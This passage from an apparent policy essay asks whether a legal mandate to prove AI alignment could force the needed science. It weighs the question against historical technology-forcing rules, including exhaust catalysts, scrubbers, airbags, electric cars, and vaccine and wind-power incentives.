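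The effect on an AI developer is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the first developer to prove that its system is aligned could sell it while its rivals waited, and that this would be worth $100 billion. Suppose the search for a proof costs $5 billion. The search is worthwhile if:

chance of finding a proof × chance that the rule holds × $100 billion > $5 billion

If the developer is certain the rule will hold, it needs a 5% chance of success to justify an attempt. If it thinks there is an even chance that legislators will give way, it needs 10%. An open scientific question weakens the case for trying in two ways. The chance of finding a proof is low or unknown, and because every rival is in the same position, mass non-compliance and an amendment are both likely. Advocates can fairly answer that the reward is enormous, and that even a long shot would be worth trying if the legislature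 seemed certain to hold firm.

### Innovation waivers

Congress also tried to reduce the risk for firms through innovation waivers, which give a firm extra time to comply, without penalties, while it develops a new technology that is expected to beat the standard or meet it more cheaply. Congress added waivers to the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act in 1977, and a similar permit to the hazardous waste law in 1984. A legislature worried that an alignment mandate would amount to a halt might well consider a similar waiver.

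Few firms used the early waivers. According to a government-commissioned study that Ashford and colleagues cite, by January 1980 the EPA had received five applications for new plants under the Clean Air Act and approved none. It had received about 18 for existing plants and approved one.

The waiver's wording was part of the trouble. For a new plant, the applicant's technology must not have been "adequately demonstrated", but the EPA also had to find that it "will operate effectively". The agency gave no guidance on how unproven a technology had to be. A developer seeking a waiver from an alignment mandate would face a worse problem. It would need evidence that its method would work to justify the extra time, but it would be asking for that time because it lacked the evidence.

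The deadlines discouraged firms too. A new plant could have up to seven years, with up to three more to install conventional equipment if the innovation failed, but an existing plant had five years and no grace period. The EPA had also put its enforcement office in charge. Officials there feared that many companies would apply just to delay compliance, so they read the law narrowly and did little to publicise the waivers.

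The waiver for the Homer City power plant in Pennsylvania worked fairly well. The plant's owner applied in 1977 to clean its coal with a new system instead of fitting a scrubber, and the EPA took several years to decide whether this counted as innovative. The system cut sulphur dioxide from more than 3.0 pounds per million Btu of heat to 1.4, still above the limit of 1.2. The EPA imposed no penalty because the company had tried in good faith and the new system promised to be cheaper and produce less waste. Ashford and colleagues call this a "fail-soft" approach and recommend it, since firms won't take risks if every near miss brings a fine.

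Fail-soft enforcement works for sulphur because a plant that misses the limit by 0.2 pounds does only slightly more damage than one that meets it. A regulator could treat measured faults in AI models the same way, for example by giving credit for making sycophancy rarer. But it would be reckless to use this approach for the possibility that a very capable system conceals harmful aims, because nobody can say how far such a system falls short of the standard.

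The hazardous waste permit is a more promising model. An applicant does not have to show in advance that its process works. The applicant may treat only as much waste as it needs to test the process, under conditions that protect health, and the EPA can shut the project down. An AI version might let research continue during a halt by allowing a developer to train and study a system in confinement but not release it. Ashford and colleagues had no evidence yet on how well the permit worked. They worried that the agency might cancel a project over a slight threat, which would deter investors. With AI, it is also uncertain whether the system would stay confined.

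Ashford and his coauthors say that regulators will seldom use waivers, even well-run ones, to promote a radical change of process, because such a change generally takes too long. They recommend waivers for adapting known technology and for speeding up radical innovations already in progress. A developer with a half-finished alignment method might benefit from a waiver, but a few extra years would be of uncertain value to a developer that did not know where to start.

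### What ten measurable hazards can tell us

The study's evidence is weaker than its confident conclusions suggest. Ashford and colleagues concede that their account is "somewhat subjective and impressionistic", though they say published studies and anecdotes support the analysis. They give no rule for choosing these ten regulations, and the same people graded both the stringency of each regulation and the industry's response. Some grades are debatable. In the chloralkali case, for instance, they call the separation of cooling water from process water a significant innovation, but in their table they grade the industry's innovations as only incremental.

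Six of the ten cases draw on the same MIT study of the chemical industry, whose results Ashford and Heaton (1979) presented in *The Effects of Health and Environmental Regulation on Technological Change*. They interviewed firms affected by the rules on lead, mercury, PCBs and vinyl chloride and tested their hypotheses statistically. The 1985 paper did not repeat this test on the later cases. Ashford and Heaton thought it unwise to generalize because so much depended on the particular rule and firm.

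None of the ten rules is a clear failure, so the study cannot show how a failed rule differs from a successful one. No one can tell how much of the change would have happened without the rules, either. Cotton mills would surely have bought better looms at some point, and Ashford and colleagues say only that the rule "probably prompted, and certainly accelerated" the modernisation.

Regulators may also have chosen standards that they expected firms to meet. Ashford and Heaton found that rules based on "feasibility" tend to stay close to what some firms already do, and that standards often require little change when industry representatives help to draft them. That would help explain why existing technology turns up so often in the ten cases. With AI, officials who write standards with the developers' help will probably ask for tests the developers can already run, so developers could comply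 without proving that their systems are aligned.

The most serious limit of these cases as evidence about an alignment mandate is that all ten rules concerned known substances. Regulators could ban a substance or set a numerical limit, such as one part of vinyl chloride per million parts of air, so a firm could tell when it had complied. A developer under an alignment mandate could not yet tell, so none of the ten cases tests a mandate that depends on an open scientific question.

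The toughest asbestos limit that Ashford and colleagues wanted, 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, was the lowest level anyone could detect. Regulators could not have enforced a stricter limit until someone built a better instrument.

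## Catalytic converters, scrubbers and electric cars: what existed when the rule was passed

Ashford and colleagues rarely recorded how developed a technology was when a rule was passed. Other researchers have traced this for controls on car exhaust and power-station smoke, and the history of electric cars is well known. These cases are a better test of whether a mandate needs a prototype to succeed.

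### Exhaust catalysts before 1970

A catalytic converter sits in a car's exhaust pipe and turns pollutants into harmless gases as they pass over a coated surface. Regulators worried about hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel), carbon monoxide, and nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns at high temperatures. The simplest converter, called an oxidation catalyst, removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides.

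Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, traces the catalytic converter to the 1950s, when companies already sold catalysts for uses such as mining machinery. In 1957 a joint research group of the American carmakers reported that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to reduce hydrocarbons from cars, but warned against expecting them soon. The group had problems with noise, heat, size and slow warm-up, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

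California then tried a small technology-forcing rule of its own. A 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of which were oxidation catalysts made by teams of chemical and parts companies. By August the carmakers had found that they could comply for 1966 with their own devices, which used no catalysts and mostly adjusted the fuel mixture and spark timing.

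In 1970 Congress set emissions limits so low that no existing technology could meet them (Johnson 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). But a converter that could meet weaker limits had existed for at least six years, and the carmakers had declined to buy it.

### The 1970 limits and the fight over delay

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976, but did not say how. A year earlier, Chrysler's director of emission control had argued in a paper called "We've done the job" that further cuts would cost $10 billion and that exhaust was less harmful than people claimed.

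The Act let the head of the EPA postpone the limits by one year. A carmaker that wanted a delay had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The EPA could not easily check these claims. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that since 1969 a legal settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions, so nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. The EPA found out by holding hearings.

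At the first hearings, in 1972, the carmakers said they could not mass-produce anything that met the limits. Engelhard, which made catalysts, said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, half the distance the law required. Later that year it announced a successful test over the full 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, which Chrysler denied.

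The EPA therefore learned much from a firm that hoped to sell the solution. A regulator of AI would want similar witnesses, such as independent companies that test models.

The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the delay in May 1972. Four manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) prints his response. As he understood the ruling, the court thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might shut down car production. He also understood that if he relied on a prediction that the technology would be ready, he had to show in detail that his prediction method was reliable.

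In April 1973 he granted the delay but set interim limits. California's limits were strict enough to require a converter on every new passenger car sold there, about a tenth of the country's new cars. Elsewhere he expected manufacturers to meet the limits on most models without converters. He feared that if carmakers fitted converters to every model at once, faulty parts and shortages might halt production, so he wanted them to learn on a smaller market first. The table compares the limits, in grams per mile.

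| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Congress's original target for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

Even the weaker interim limits required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions 83% lower than those of a car with no controls. Most 1975 cars had converters, including every General Motors car and about 70% of Fords. General Motors had spent heavily on the technology and found that it saved fuel, so it told Congress that converters were ready, while Ford and Chrysler asked for a freeze.

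The converters also needed lead-free petrol, so the carmakers' success depended on a rule that bound another industry, the oil companies.

### Nitrogen oxides and the three-way converter

The original target for nitrogen oxides was much harder to meet. Chemists had known for some years that a catalyst containing rhodium could break down nitrogen oxides, and in 1973 Universal Oil Products proposed a "three-way" converter that would remove all three pollutants. It worked well only if the engine received about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. Nitrogen oxides escaped if there was too much air, and hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide escaped if there was too much fuel.

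Carmakers could hold the mixture that steady by connecting an oxygen sensor in the exhaust to a small computer that adjusted the fuel. Bosch built a sensor that lasted 15,000 miles, Engelhard supplied a catalyst of platinum and rhodium, and Volvo and Saab put the system into cars. Dexter quotes a General Motors vice president calling the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California announced that Volvo's test cars had met all the original targets.

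Ford's chief of car engineering dismissed the announcement as "half a press release". Critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the EPA's, that the Volvo had only four cylinders, and that its sensor needed regular replacement. Major components had to last 50,000 miles, but the EPA apparently did not count the sensor as one. Even so, these Volvos used less fuel than the company's more polluting models, and General Motors planned to fit three-way systems to all its American cars from 1981.

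Engineers had to develop new technology after 1970 to achieve this, so it is a good example of a rule leading to a product that did not yet exist. Dexter thinks serious work on the system began when Congress passed the limits and cheap electronics, which the law did not produce, became available.

The carmakers met the targets for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide about five or six years late. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that Congress moved the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the carbon monoxide target to 1981, although Dexter's table lists 1982 for carbon monoxide. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Johnson reports that the national figure did not fall below the original 0.4 until 2001, under a voluntary agreement. A few Volvos had met that limit by the original deadline year, but the industry as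 a whole took 25 years longer.

### The same carmakers and the airbag

Airbags show that a mandate can fail even when a working device exists. In 1970 the federal road-safety agency ruled that new cars must protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors field-tested them in 1,000 cars in the 1973 model year and then offered them as an option. It sold only about 10,000 and withdrew them in 1977. In 1988 Chrysler became the first carmaker to make them standard across its domestic cars.

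Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that airbags were no more complex or costly than converters, and that the difference came from politics and how officials ran the two rules. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this argument, in which the EPA seemed more credible than the safety agency because it needed an Act of Congress to extend its deadlines, while the safety agency could postpone its own. They doubt this is the full explanation, because carmakers and their suppliers had to develop both technologies together and nobody had compared the engineering closely.

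If Gerard and Lave are right, an AI mandate that officials could postpone on their own would put less pressure on developers than one that only Congress could relax. But Congress repeatedly relaxed the car limits, so it cannot promise to keep an AI mandate strict.

Lee and colleagues also counted 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Both counts rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. The safety patents covered more than airbags, including seat belts and tyres, but they rose in the 1970s even though the airbag rule was failing. A surge of patents is therefore weak evidence that firms are close to complying with a rule.

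### How far beyond existing technology a regulator may go

Congress wrote the 1970 car emission limits into the statute, so no official had to show that they were achievable. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court similarly held that a state could set limits a power plant had no feasible way to meet, if the state needed them to make the air healthy. A legislature could probably require proof of alignment in the same way, and a developer could not defeat the law in court just by showing that the proof was impossible.

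Judges are more demanding when a statute tells an agency to set standards that industry can achieve. In two cases, the appeals court in Washington explained what an agency must show.

*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980) concerned the rule on lead in workplace air that Ashford and colleagues studied. OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls that met the limit in most of its operations. The agency could rely on equipment already in use, or on technology already conceived that firms could refine and distribute before the deadline. The court upheld the rule for the main lead industries but sent it back to OSHA for many smaller ones, because the agency had not shown they could comply.

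*NRDC v. EPA* (1981) concerned soot from diesel cars. The EPA had based its limit for 1985 models on a trap that would catch the soot and burn it off, which manufacturers were still developing. General Motors called the limit too strict, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called it too weak. The court upheld it and said what an agency must do when it relies on an unfinished technology:

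- answer any theoretical objections to the technology
- identify the major steps needed to finish it
- give plausible reasons for thinking that industry can complete each step in time.

The court allowed the EPA more freedom because the deadline was several years away and the agency could revise the limit if its prediction proved wrong. The agency later postponed the limit by two years.

An agency could meet this test for some AI rules. If it required developers to cut sycophancy by half within two years, officials could name training methods that have already reduced it and the further work needed on larger models. The test would be much harder to meet for a standard that required proof of alignment. Officials could name interpretability as the technology, but they would have to answer the objection that nobody can tell when the search for hidden aims is complete. They would also have to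 list the remaining steps, which researchers cannot yet do.

These rulings interpret particular statutes, and a legislature could write an AI law that doesn't require standards to be feasible. But if a bill like the SAFE AI Act let officials set the standards and required those standards to be achievable, a court might well strike down one that demanded proof no known method could provide.

Judges can also reject a rule because of how it measures compliance. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), another appeals court agreed that the safety agency could require technology that did not yet exist, but sent its airbag rule back. The statute called for objective standards, and the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough to give repeatable results. The agency could fix this by describing the dummy better. An alignment test whose result depended on who ran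 it would be open to the same challenge and would be harder to fix.

### Scrubbers for power stations

Scrubbers were much more developed than car catalysts when the law required them. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust, usually by spraying the gas with a mixture of water and limestone. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, report that power stations in London used scrubbers as early as 1926. American utilities did not adopt them for another forty years, and in 1971 only three commercial units were operating in the United States.

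The 1970 Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for new plants on technology it considered adequately demonstrated. In December 1971 the EPA set a limit of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu of heat. Depending on its coal, a plant had to remove from 0 to 85% of its sulphur dioxide. It could comply by using a scrubber, cleaner coal or treated coal.

Utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers had not been proven well enough. They had some basis for this, because early scrubbers corroded and clogged with mineral deposits, which workers had to clear with shovels, jackhammers and even dynamite. The EPA responded by funding three prototype scrubbers at a Kentucky power station in 1972, each able to treat the exhaust from 10 megawatts of capacity. In 1973 it started a conference where utilities, suppliers and researchers could exchange what they had learned. The agency's research spending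 peaked in 1975, when it was trying to establish beyond doubt that scrubbers worked.

In 1979 the EPA tightened the rule for new plants, requiring them to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, even from low-sulphur coal. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95%, and the cost of building one had halved over about twenty years. In 88 American plants, running costs fell to 83% of their previous level each time the total electricity generated with scrubbing doubled. After four doublings they would be about 47% of the starting figure. Part of the saving came from hiring chemical engineers and specially trained operators.

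Taylor and colleagues counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control. Before 1970 inventors never filed more than four a year, although the government had funded research since the 1950s. After 1970 they never filed fewer than 76. Filings began to rise in 1967, when Congress was considering national standards, so inventors seem to have acted partly because they expected regulation.

Taylor and colleagues then tested whether laws or public research spending better explained the yearly changes. In their broadest set of patents, the timing of laws and proposed laws accounted for 39% of the variation and research spending for 4%. In a narrower set from 1975 onwards, laws accounted for 64% and spending for almost nothing. These figures probably overstate the role of the laws, because the researchers decided which years to count as inventors' likely response to each law. They also had no figures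 for private research spending. The jump around 1970 is more convincing because it is so large.

This is strong evidence against what Taylor and colleagues call "RD&D and wait", in which government funds research and regulates only when the technology is mature. Anyone who wants to delay AI rules until the science is ready should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence that a mandate can answer an open scientific question, because a regulator in 1970 could measure the gas entering and leaving a scrubber and see how far the scrubber fell short. The rule turned a poor technology into a good one and spread it across the country. Ashford would call the improvement incremental innovation.

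Strict rules can also close off a line of research. Patents on cleaning coal before burning it fell sharply after 1979, because the methods on sale removed less than 30% of the sulphur and could not meet the new standard. An alignment rule built around one kind of evidence could draw researchers away from other kinds, which would be harmful if officials had chosen the wrong one.

### California's electric cars

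In January 1990 General Motors showed the Impact, a fast, streamlined electric car that people could drive. That September the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, adopted a mandate for cars with no tailpipe emissions. These had to make up at least 2% of the cars that the largest manufacturers offered for sale in California from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Of the cars that could meet the requirement, only battery cars were close to ready.

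A prototype existed, but its battery was poor. The production version, the EV1, which General Motors leased from late 1996, carried about half a tonne of lead-acid batteries that held roughly as much energy as half a gallon of petrol. Electric motors waste much less energy than petrol engines, so this was enough for a short daily commute but not for a family's only car.

A car that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours a mile needs 60 kilowatt-hours to travel 300 miles. Lead-acid batteries store about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so the battery would weigh about 1,700 kilograms, more than many cars. Good lithium-ion packs now store 160 watt-hours per kilogram, which cuts the weight to about 375 kilograms.

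In 1991 the three big American carmakers formed a research consortium with federal money to develop better batteries. A panel of experts told the Air Resources Board in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready by 1998. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002, keeping only the 10% requirement for 2003, which it later weakened. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, note that California eased its targets several times because carmakers had missed them, and began giving credit for hybrids and natural-gas cars. General Motors ended the EV1 programme and destroyed most of the cars.

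The lithium-ion battery that eventually worked in electric cars came from the portable electronics industry. Sony began selling it in 1991, and in 2008 Tesla put thousands of laptop-style cells into its first car. Electric cars reached about a tenth of California's new car sales only in the early 2020s, nearly two decades after the original deadline.

The mandate still helped electric cars spread. Even in its weakened form, it let their makers sell credits to companies that fell short of its requirements, and Tesla earned $68 million from these sales in the first quarter of 2013, when it reported its first profit. But the technology existed by then, and the claim that the 1990 deadlines produced the battery is much harder to defend.

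#### Did California ask for too much?

Hart, whose twelve conditions include a promising technical path, judged that California had overreached. The schedule supports his judgment, because the board set a deadline for a battery that nobody knew how to build. But more recent evidence suggests that rules can push firms towards zero-emission cars.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied 3,646 patent holders from 2000 to 2016. They looked at limits on fuel use and carbon dioxide in the European Union, the United States and Japan, not at California's mandate. They counted only inventions that someone had tried to patent in all three places, since firms rarely pay for that unless they think an invention is valuable.

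They measured stringency by how fast the average carmaker had to improve to meet the latest announced target. In 2009, for example, new European cars emitted an average of 145.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and the EU required 130 by 2015. Carmakers had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, or about 2.6 grams a year. They set stringency to zero if a limit was voluntary or the average car already met it.

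Stricter standards led to more patents on clean cars, and electric and hydrogen vehicles accounted for the effect. When stringency plus one rose by 10%, clean patents rose by almost 2%. By that estimate, the 2009 announcement would have led a firm that sold only in Europe to file about 28% more clean patents. Fuel taxes also raised clean patenting, though less reliably. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no sign that standards reduced research on petrol engines.

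These results are consistent with Hart's verdict, because carmakers facing the new limits had two advantages that they lacked under California's 1990 mandate. The limits never required a zero-emission vehicle, so a firm whose electric research failed could still comply by making better petrol cars. Expensive electric cars were also already on sale, so researchers could buy and take apart what they were trying to improve.

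The study's other limitation is that it measures patents rather than cars. Clean patents overtook patents on petrol engines in 2009, just as the EU announced its first mandatory limits, so the shift had begun before those limits could have had much effect. The researchers control for each firm's past patents and for trends common to all firms, which makes their estimate more credible than a simple comparison of dates. They acknowledge that expectations about clean technology could have influenced both the rules and the research, but think this unlikely.

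### What the prototypes were worth

The table compares how much technology existed when each rule passed with what engineers still had to develop.

| Rule | What existed | What engineers still had to develop | When industry met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars, due 1975 | Converters that California certified in 1964 | Durability and mass production | 1980 to 1982 |
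| Nitrogen oxides from cars, due 1976 | Catalysts known to chemists | An oxygen sensor and electronic fuel control | Volvo test cars in 1976; nationally about 2001 |
| Sulphur dioxide from new power plants, 1971 | Scrubbers in commercial use | Reliability and better chemistry | During the 1970s, with scrubbers or cleaner coal |
| Zero-emission cars in California, due 1998 to 2003 | A car that people could drive | A battery several times lighter | Early 2020s |

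Having a device that already worked clearly helped. Scrubbers and oxidation catalysts were the furthest along, and engineers improved both within about a decade. But General Motors had a working electric car and working airbags, and neither the electric car rule nor the airbag rule succeeded on time. The electric car's battery was far too weak. The airbag rule seems to have been held up because regulators were unwilling to hold to a deadline.

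The three-way converter is the best evidence for the view that a mandate can produce new technology. Nobody was selling the system in 1970, and engineers took about six years to learn how to control combustion much more precisely than before. They also knew their exact target, an air-to-fuel ratio of 14.5 to 1, and could find out within hours from an exhaust test whether they had succeeded.

Battery researchers also had a clear goal, measured in watt-hours per kilogram, and still took about twenty years, so a measurable goal is not enough. Researchers have not even agreed on what to measure to demonstrate alignment, which is a bigger gap than any in the table.

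## Whether demand from law or markets reaches basic research

A developer that had to prove its system was aligned would need new science before it could do much engineering. Many economists think a deadline or a guaranteed buyer leads firms to finish and sell what researchers already partly understand, but does little to produce new understanding. Most of the evidence comes from subsidies, guaranteed purchases and public campaigns, because legislatures have rarely ordered companies to answer an open scientific question.

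### Wants that went unmet for centuries

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler argued from patent records that inventors follow sales. He thought that, given the state of science, they could respond to demand about as easily in one industry as in another.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) that some sciences mature long before others. Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries badly wanted better navigation and better medicine. Navigation improved because mathematicians and astronomers already knew enough to help. Medicine improved little until bacteriology developed in the late nineteenth century, although sick people had long been willing to pay for cures. Rosenberg agreed that demand matters, but he thought the state of science sets the cost of an invention, which is infinite while the necessary knowledge is missing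 and falls as that knowledge grows.

An HIV vaccine is a more recent example. Researchers identified the virus in the early 1980s, and a good vaccine would have had millions of customers and many governments eager to pay for it, but forty years later none had been licensed.

By the late 1970s, many studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation. If they were right, governments had less reason to fund basic research. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and rejected their conclusion. According to AcaWiki's summary, they criticized the researchers for defining demand too broadly, leaving out basic research, and studying how technologies spread instead of how people invented them. Some had also picked their cases by outcome, and a study of successful products will always find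 demand because products that nobody wants do not succeed.

The answer can also depend on how far back a researcher looks. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced the development of 20 weapons systems, mostly back to 1945, and attributed only about 0.3% of the key events to science done without a practical aim. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, over about 50 years and classed about 70% of the key events as research with no practical aim.

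Scherer (1981), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, retested Schmookler's theory and found that higher demand went with more inventions, but the link was much weaker for industrial materials. He also found that technological opportunity influenced where inventions appeared. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, reviewed the studies on both sides and found them inconclusive as a whole. The question is hard to settle partly because counts of inventions mix early research with late development.

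### Vaccines that were already on the shelf

The economist Amy Finkelstein separated the stages in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). She used three American policies that officials adopted only to get more people vaccinated, but that also made certain vaccines more profitable. A compensation fund created in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for flu vaccination.

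The policies affected six vaccines, two of which covered combinations of diseases. Finkelstein compared them with vaccines against 26 other diseases. Vaccine makers use much the same technology whatever the disease, so research activity for the other 26 shows roughly what would have happened without the policies. For each stage of research, she estimated the extra increase in activity for the affected diseases relative to the other 26. The ranges in the table are calculated from her standard errors.

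| Stage | Average per disease per year | Change after the policies | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed by companies | 0.27 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.44 |
| Patents filed by non-profit bodies | 0.19 | +0.12 | −0.08 to +0.32 |
| New trials in animals | 0.46 | +0.12 | −0.22 to +0.45 |
| New trials in people | 0.48 | +1.21 | +0.85 to +1.57 |

Human trials rose by about 2.5 times the average. Once a policy had been in place for seven years, regulators also approved 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease. Finkelstein found no clear change in the earlier stages of research, even when she allowed for delays of up to ten years.

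This is the best evidence for the sceptics, but it doesn't show that early research failed to grow. Company patents may have risen by about three quarters, or not at all. Finkelstein warns that the early-stage data are poor, partly because researchers patent only a small share of successful basic work on vaccines. But even at the top of the estimated ranges, early research grew less in proportion than human trials did.

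Her explanation is that companies had shelved feasible products after animal trials because demand was too low. When the market grew, they tested these products in people, which is why trials increased within about a year. Firms that already sold a vaccine ran nearly all the new trials in the first three years. AI developers have a similar stock of methods for measurable faults such as sycophancy, but they have no proof of alignment in reserve.

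The policies also put fairly mild pressure on companies. All six vaccines already existed, so a company could profit without inventing anything. The hepatitis B vaccine already worked about 95% of the time, so basic research could improve it little. Flu vaccines had more room for improvement, and in 2003 regulators approved a nasal spray that was 85% effective in healthy adults, compared with 58% for the best earlier vaccine. Finkelstein attributes this improvement to the Medicare decision, but only by extrapolating from her other results. She leaves open whether larger or differently designed incentives would stimulate basic research. A developer facing an alignment mandate could lose its whole market, a much larger incentive than any of these companies had.

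### Wind power's missing inventions

A larger incentive came in the 1980s, when state and federal tax credits and generous electricity contracts created a multi-billion-dollar market for wind turbines in California. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) used the number of times later patents cited a patent as a sign of its importance, and found that filings of highly cited patents fell sharply just as the market took off.

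Nemet (2007), a thesis on the same case, identifies 73 wind patents that collected at least five citations within five years. Inventors filed 71% of these before 1981, when California's first wind project went up, and only five between 1982 and 1991, the peak years of the boom. The cost of Californian wind power still fell by a factor of ten, because engineers made many small improvements to one design, a turbine with three blades facing the wind. About 70% of the highly cited patents had covered other designs, and work on those designs nearly stopped.

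Nemet gives three explanations. First, companies settled quickly on the three-blade design, which left little room for a radical alternative. Second, inventors could not rely on the policies lasting. Tax credits went from 10% to 50% and back to zero within five years, and the generous contracts were on offer for only thirty months. A developer could build a wind farm in under two years, but an inventor might have to wait much longer for a return. Third, federal spending on wind research peaked at $160 million in 1979 and then declined, and the number of patents rose and fell with it. Nemet cannot separate these causes. Patenting picked up again after 1998, when the subsidies were much smaller but wind power was nearly competitive without them, which suggests that inventors had discounted a market that depended on politicians.

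*Induced Innovation and Carbon Pricing* (2011), from the think tank ITIF, similarly argues that a carbon price alone will not bring about radical energy technology. It is a policy argument, and Nemet's figures are better evidence.

The comparison with an alignment mandate is imperfect, though. California paid for any turbine that generated electricity, so companies had good reason to refine the one they had. Existing alignment methods would not satisfy a mandate, so developers would have more reason than the turbine makers to look for something different. The scrubber and car-emissions studies support this, since inventors filed more patents when rules became stricter. The short life of the subsidies is a closer parallel, because an alignment mandate that nobody could meet would also look temporary.

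### Paying for a vaccine that does not exist

An advance market commitment rewards only new products. Donors promise to top up the price of a future vaccine if it meets technical standards, and its maker agrees to sell it close to the cost of production. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed this in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to be an attractive market for drug companies.

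*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) distinguishes technologically close targets from distant ones. For a close target, the research is nearly finished, and the main problem is getting companies to build enough factories. For a distant one, the incentive has to pay for research, and the donor may know very little about whether it can succeed.

The only full trial they report was for a product already close to completion. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and versions for the other strains were in late clinical trials. Three companies eventually qualified, and health workers immunised more than 150 million children.

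Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries introduced at about the same time without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did. They concede that nobody can say what would have happened without the money. All three economists had helped design the scheme, and their paper did not go through full peer review, according to *Unjournal Evals*, an independent evaluation.

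Nobody has tried the scheme on a distant target at this scale. Kremer and colleagues suggest this is because a company with a nearly finished product lobbies harder than one with an early idea, and politicians prefer a success that arrives while they are still in office. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*, a digest of the paper, repeats their hope that a commitment for something like malaria would do even more good, but this is a prediction from theory. The first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use, in 2021, took the drug company GSK and its partners, including the US Army, more than thirty years and a great deal of grant money to develop.

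Even the economists who favour advance market commitments want them to supplement research grants. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) add in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

Another obstacle is that donors could not yet write a contract to pay for a proof of alignment, since nobody can say what result would earn the money. They can write one for a malaria vaccine before anyone has invented it, because they can state how many cases it must prevent.

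### The National Cancer Act

In 1971 American politicians set the goal of curing cancer, which depended on unsolved science, and funded the research. Campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker had bought newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The House of Representatives had called for cancer to be conquered by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. In January 1971 Nixon asked for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act.

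Scientists disagreed about whether they knew enough for an all-out effort to cure cancer. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, compared such an effort to attempting a moon landing without Newton's laws of gravity. Sidney Farber, who had produced the first remissions in childhood leukaemia, told Congress that doctors had often found cures long before anyone understood how they worked, and that dying patients could not wait for the basic research. Some advocates of an alignment mandate make an argument similar to Farber's.

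The Act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and let the head of the National Cancer Institute submit its budget directly to the president. The institute's spending rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. The Act did not require anyone to cure cancer or to stop work until a cure was found, so it is a test of targeted funding, not of a mandate.

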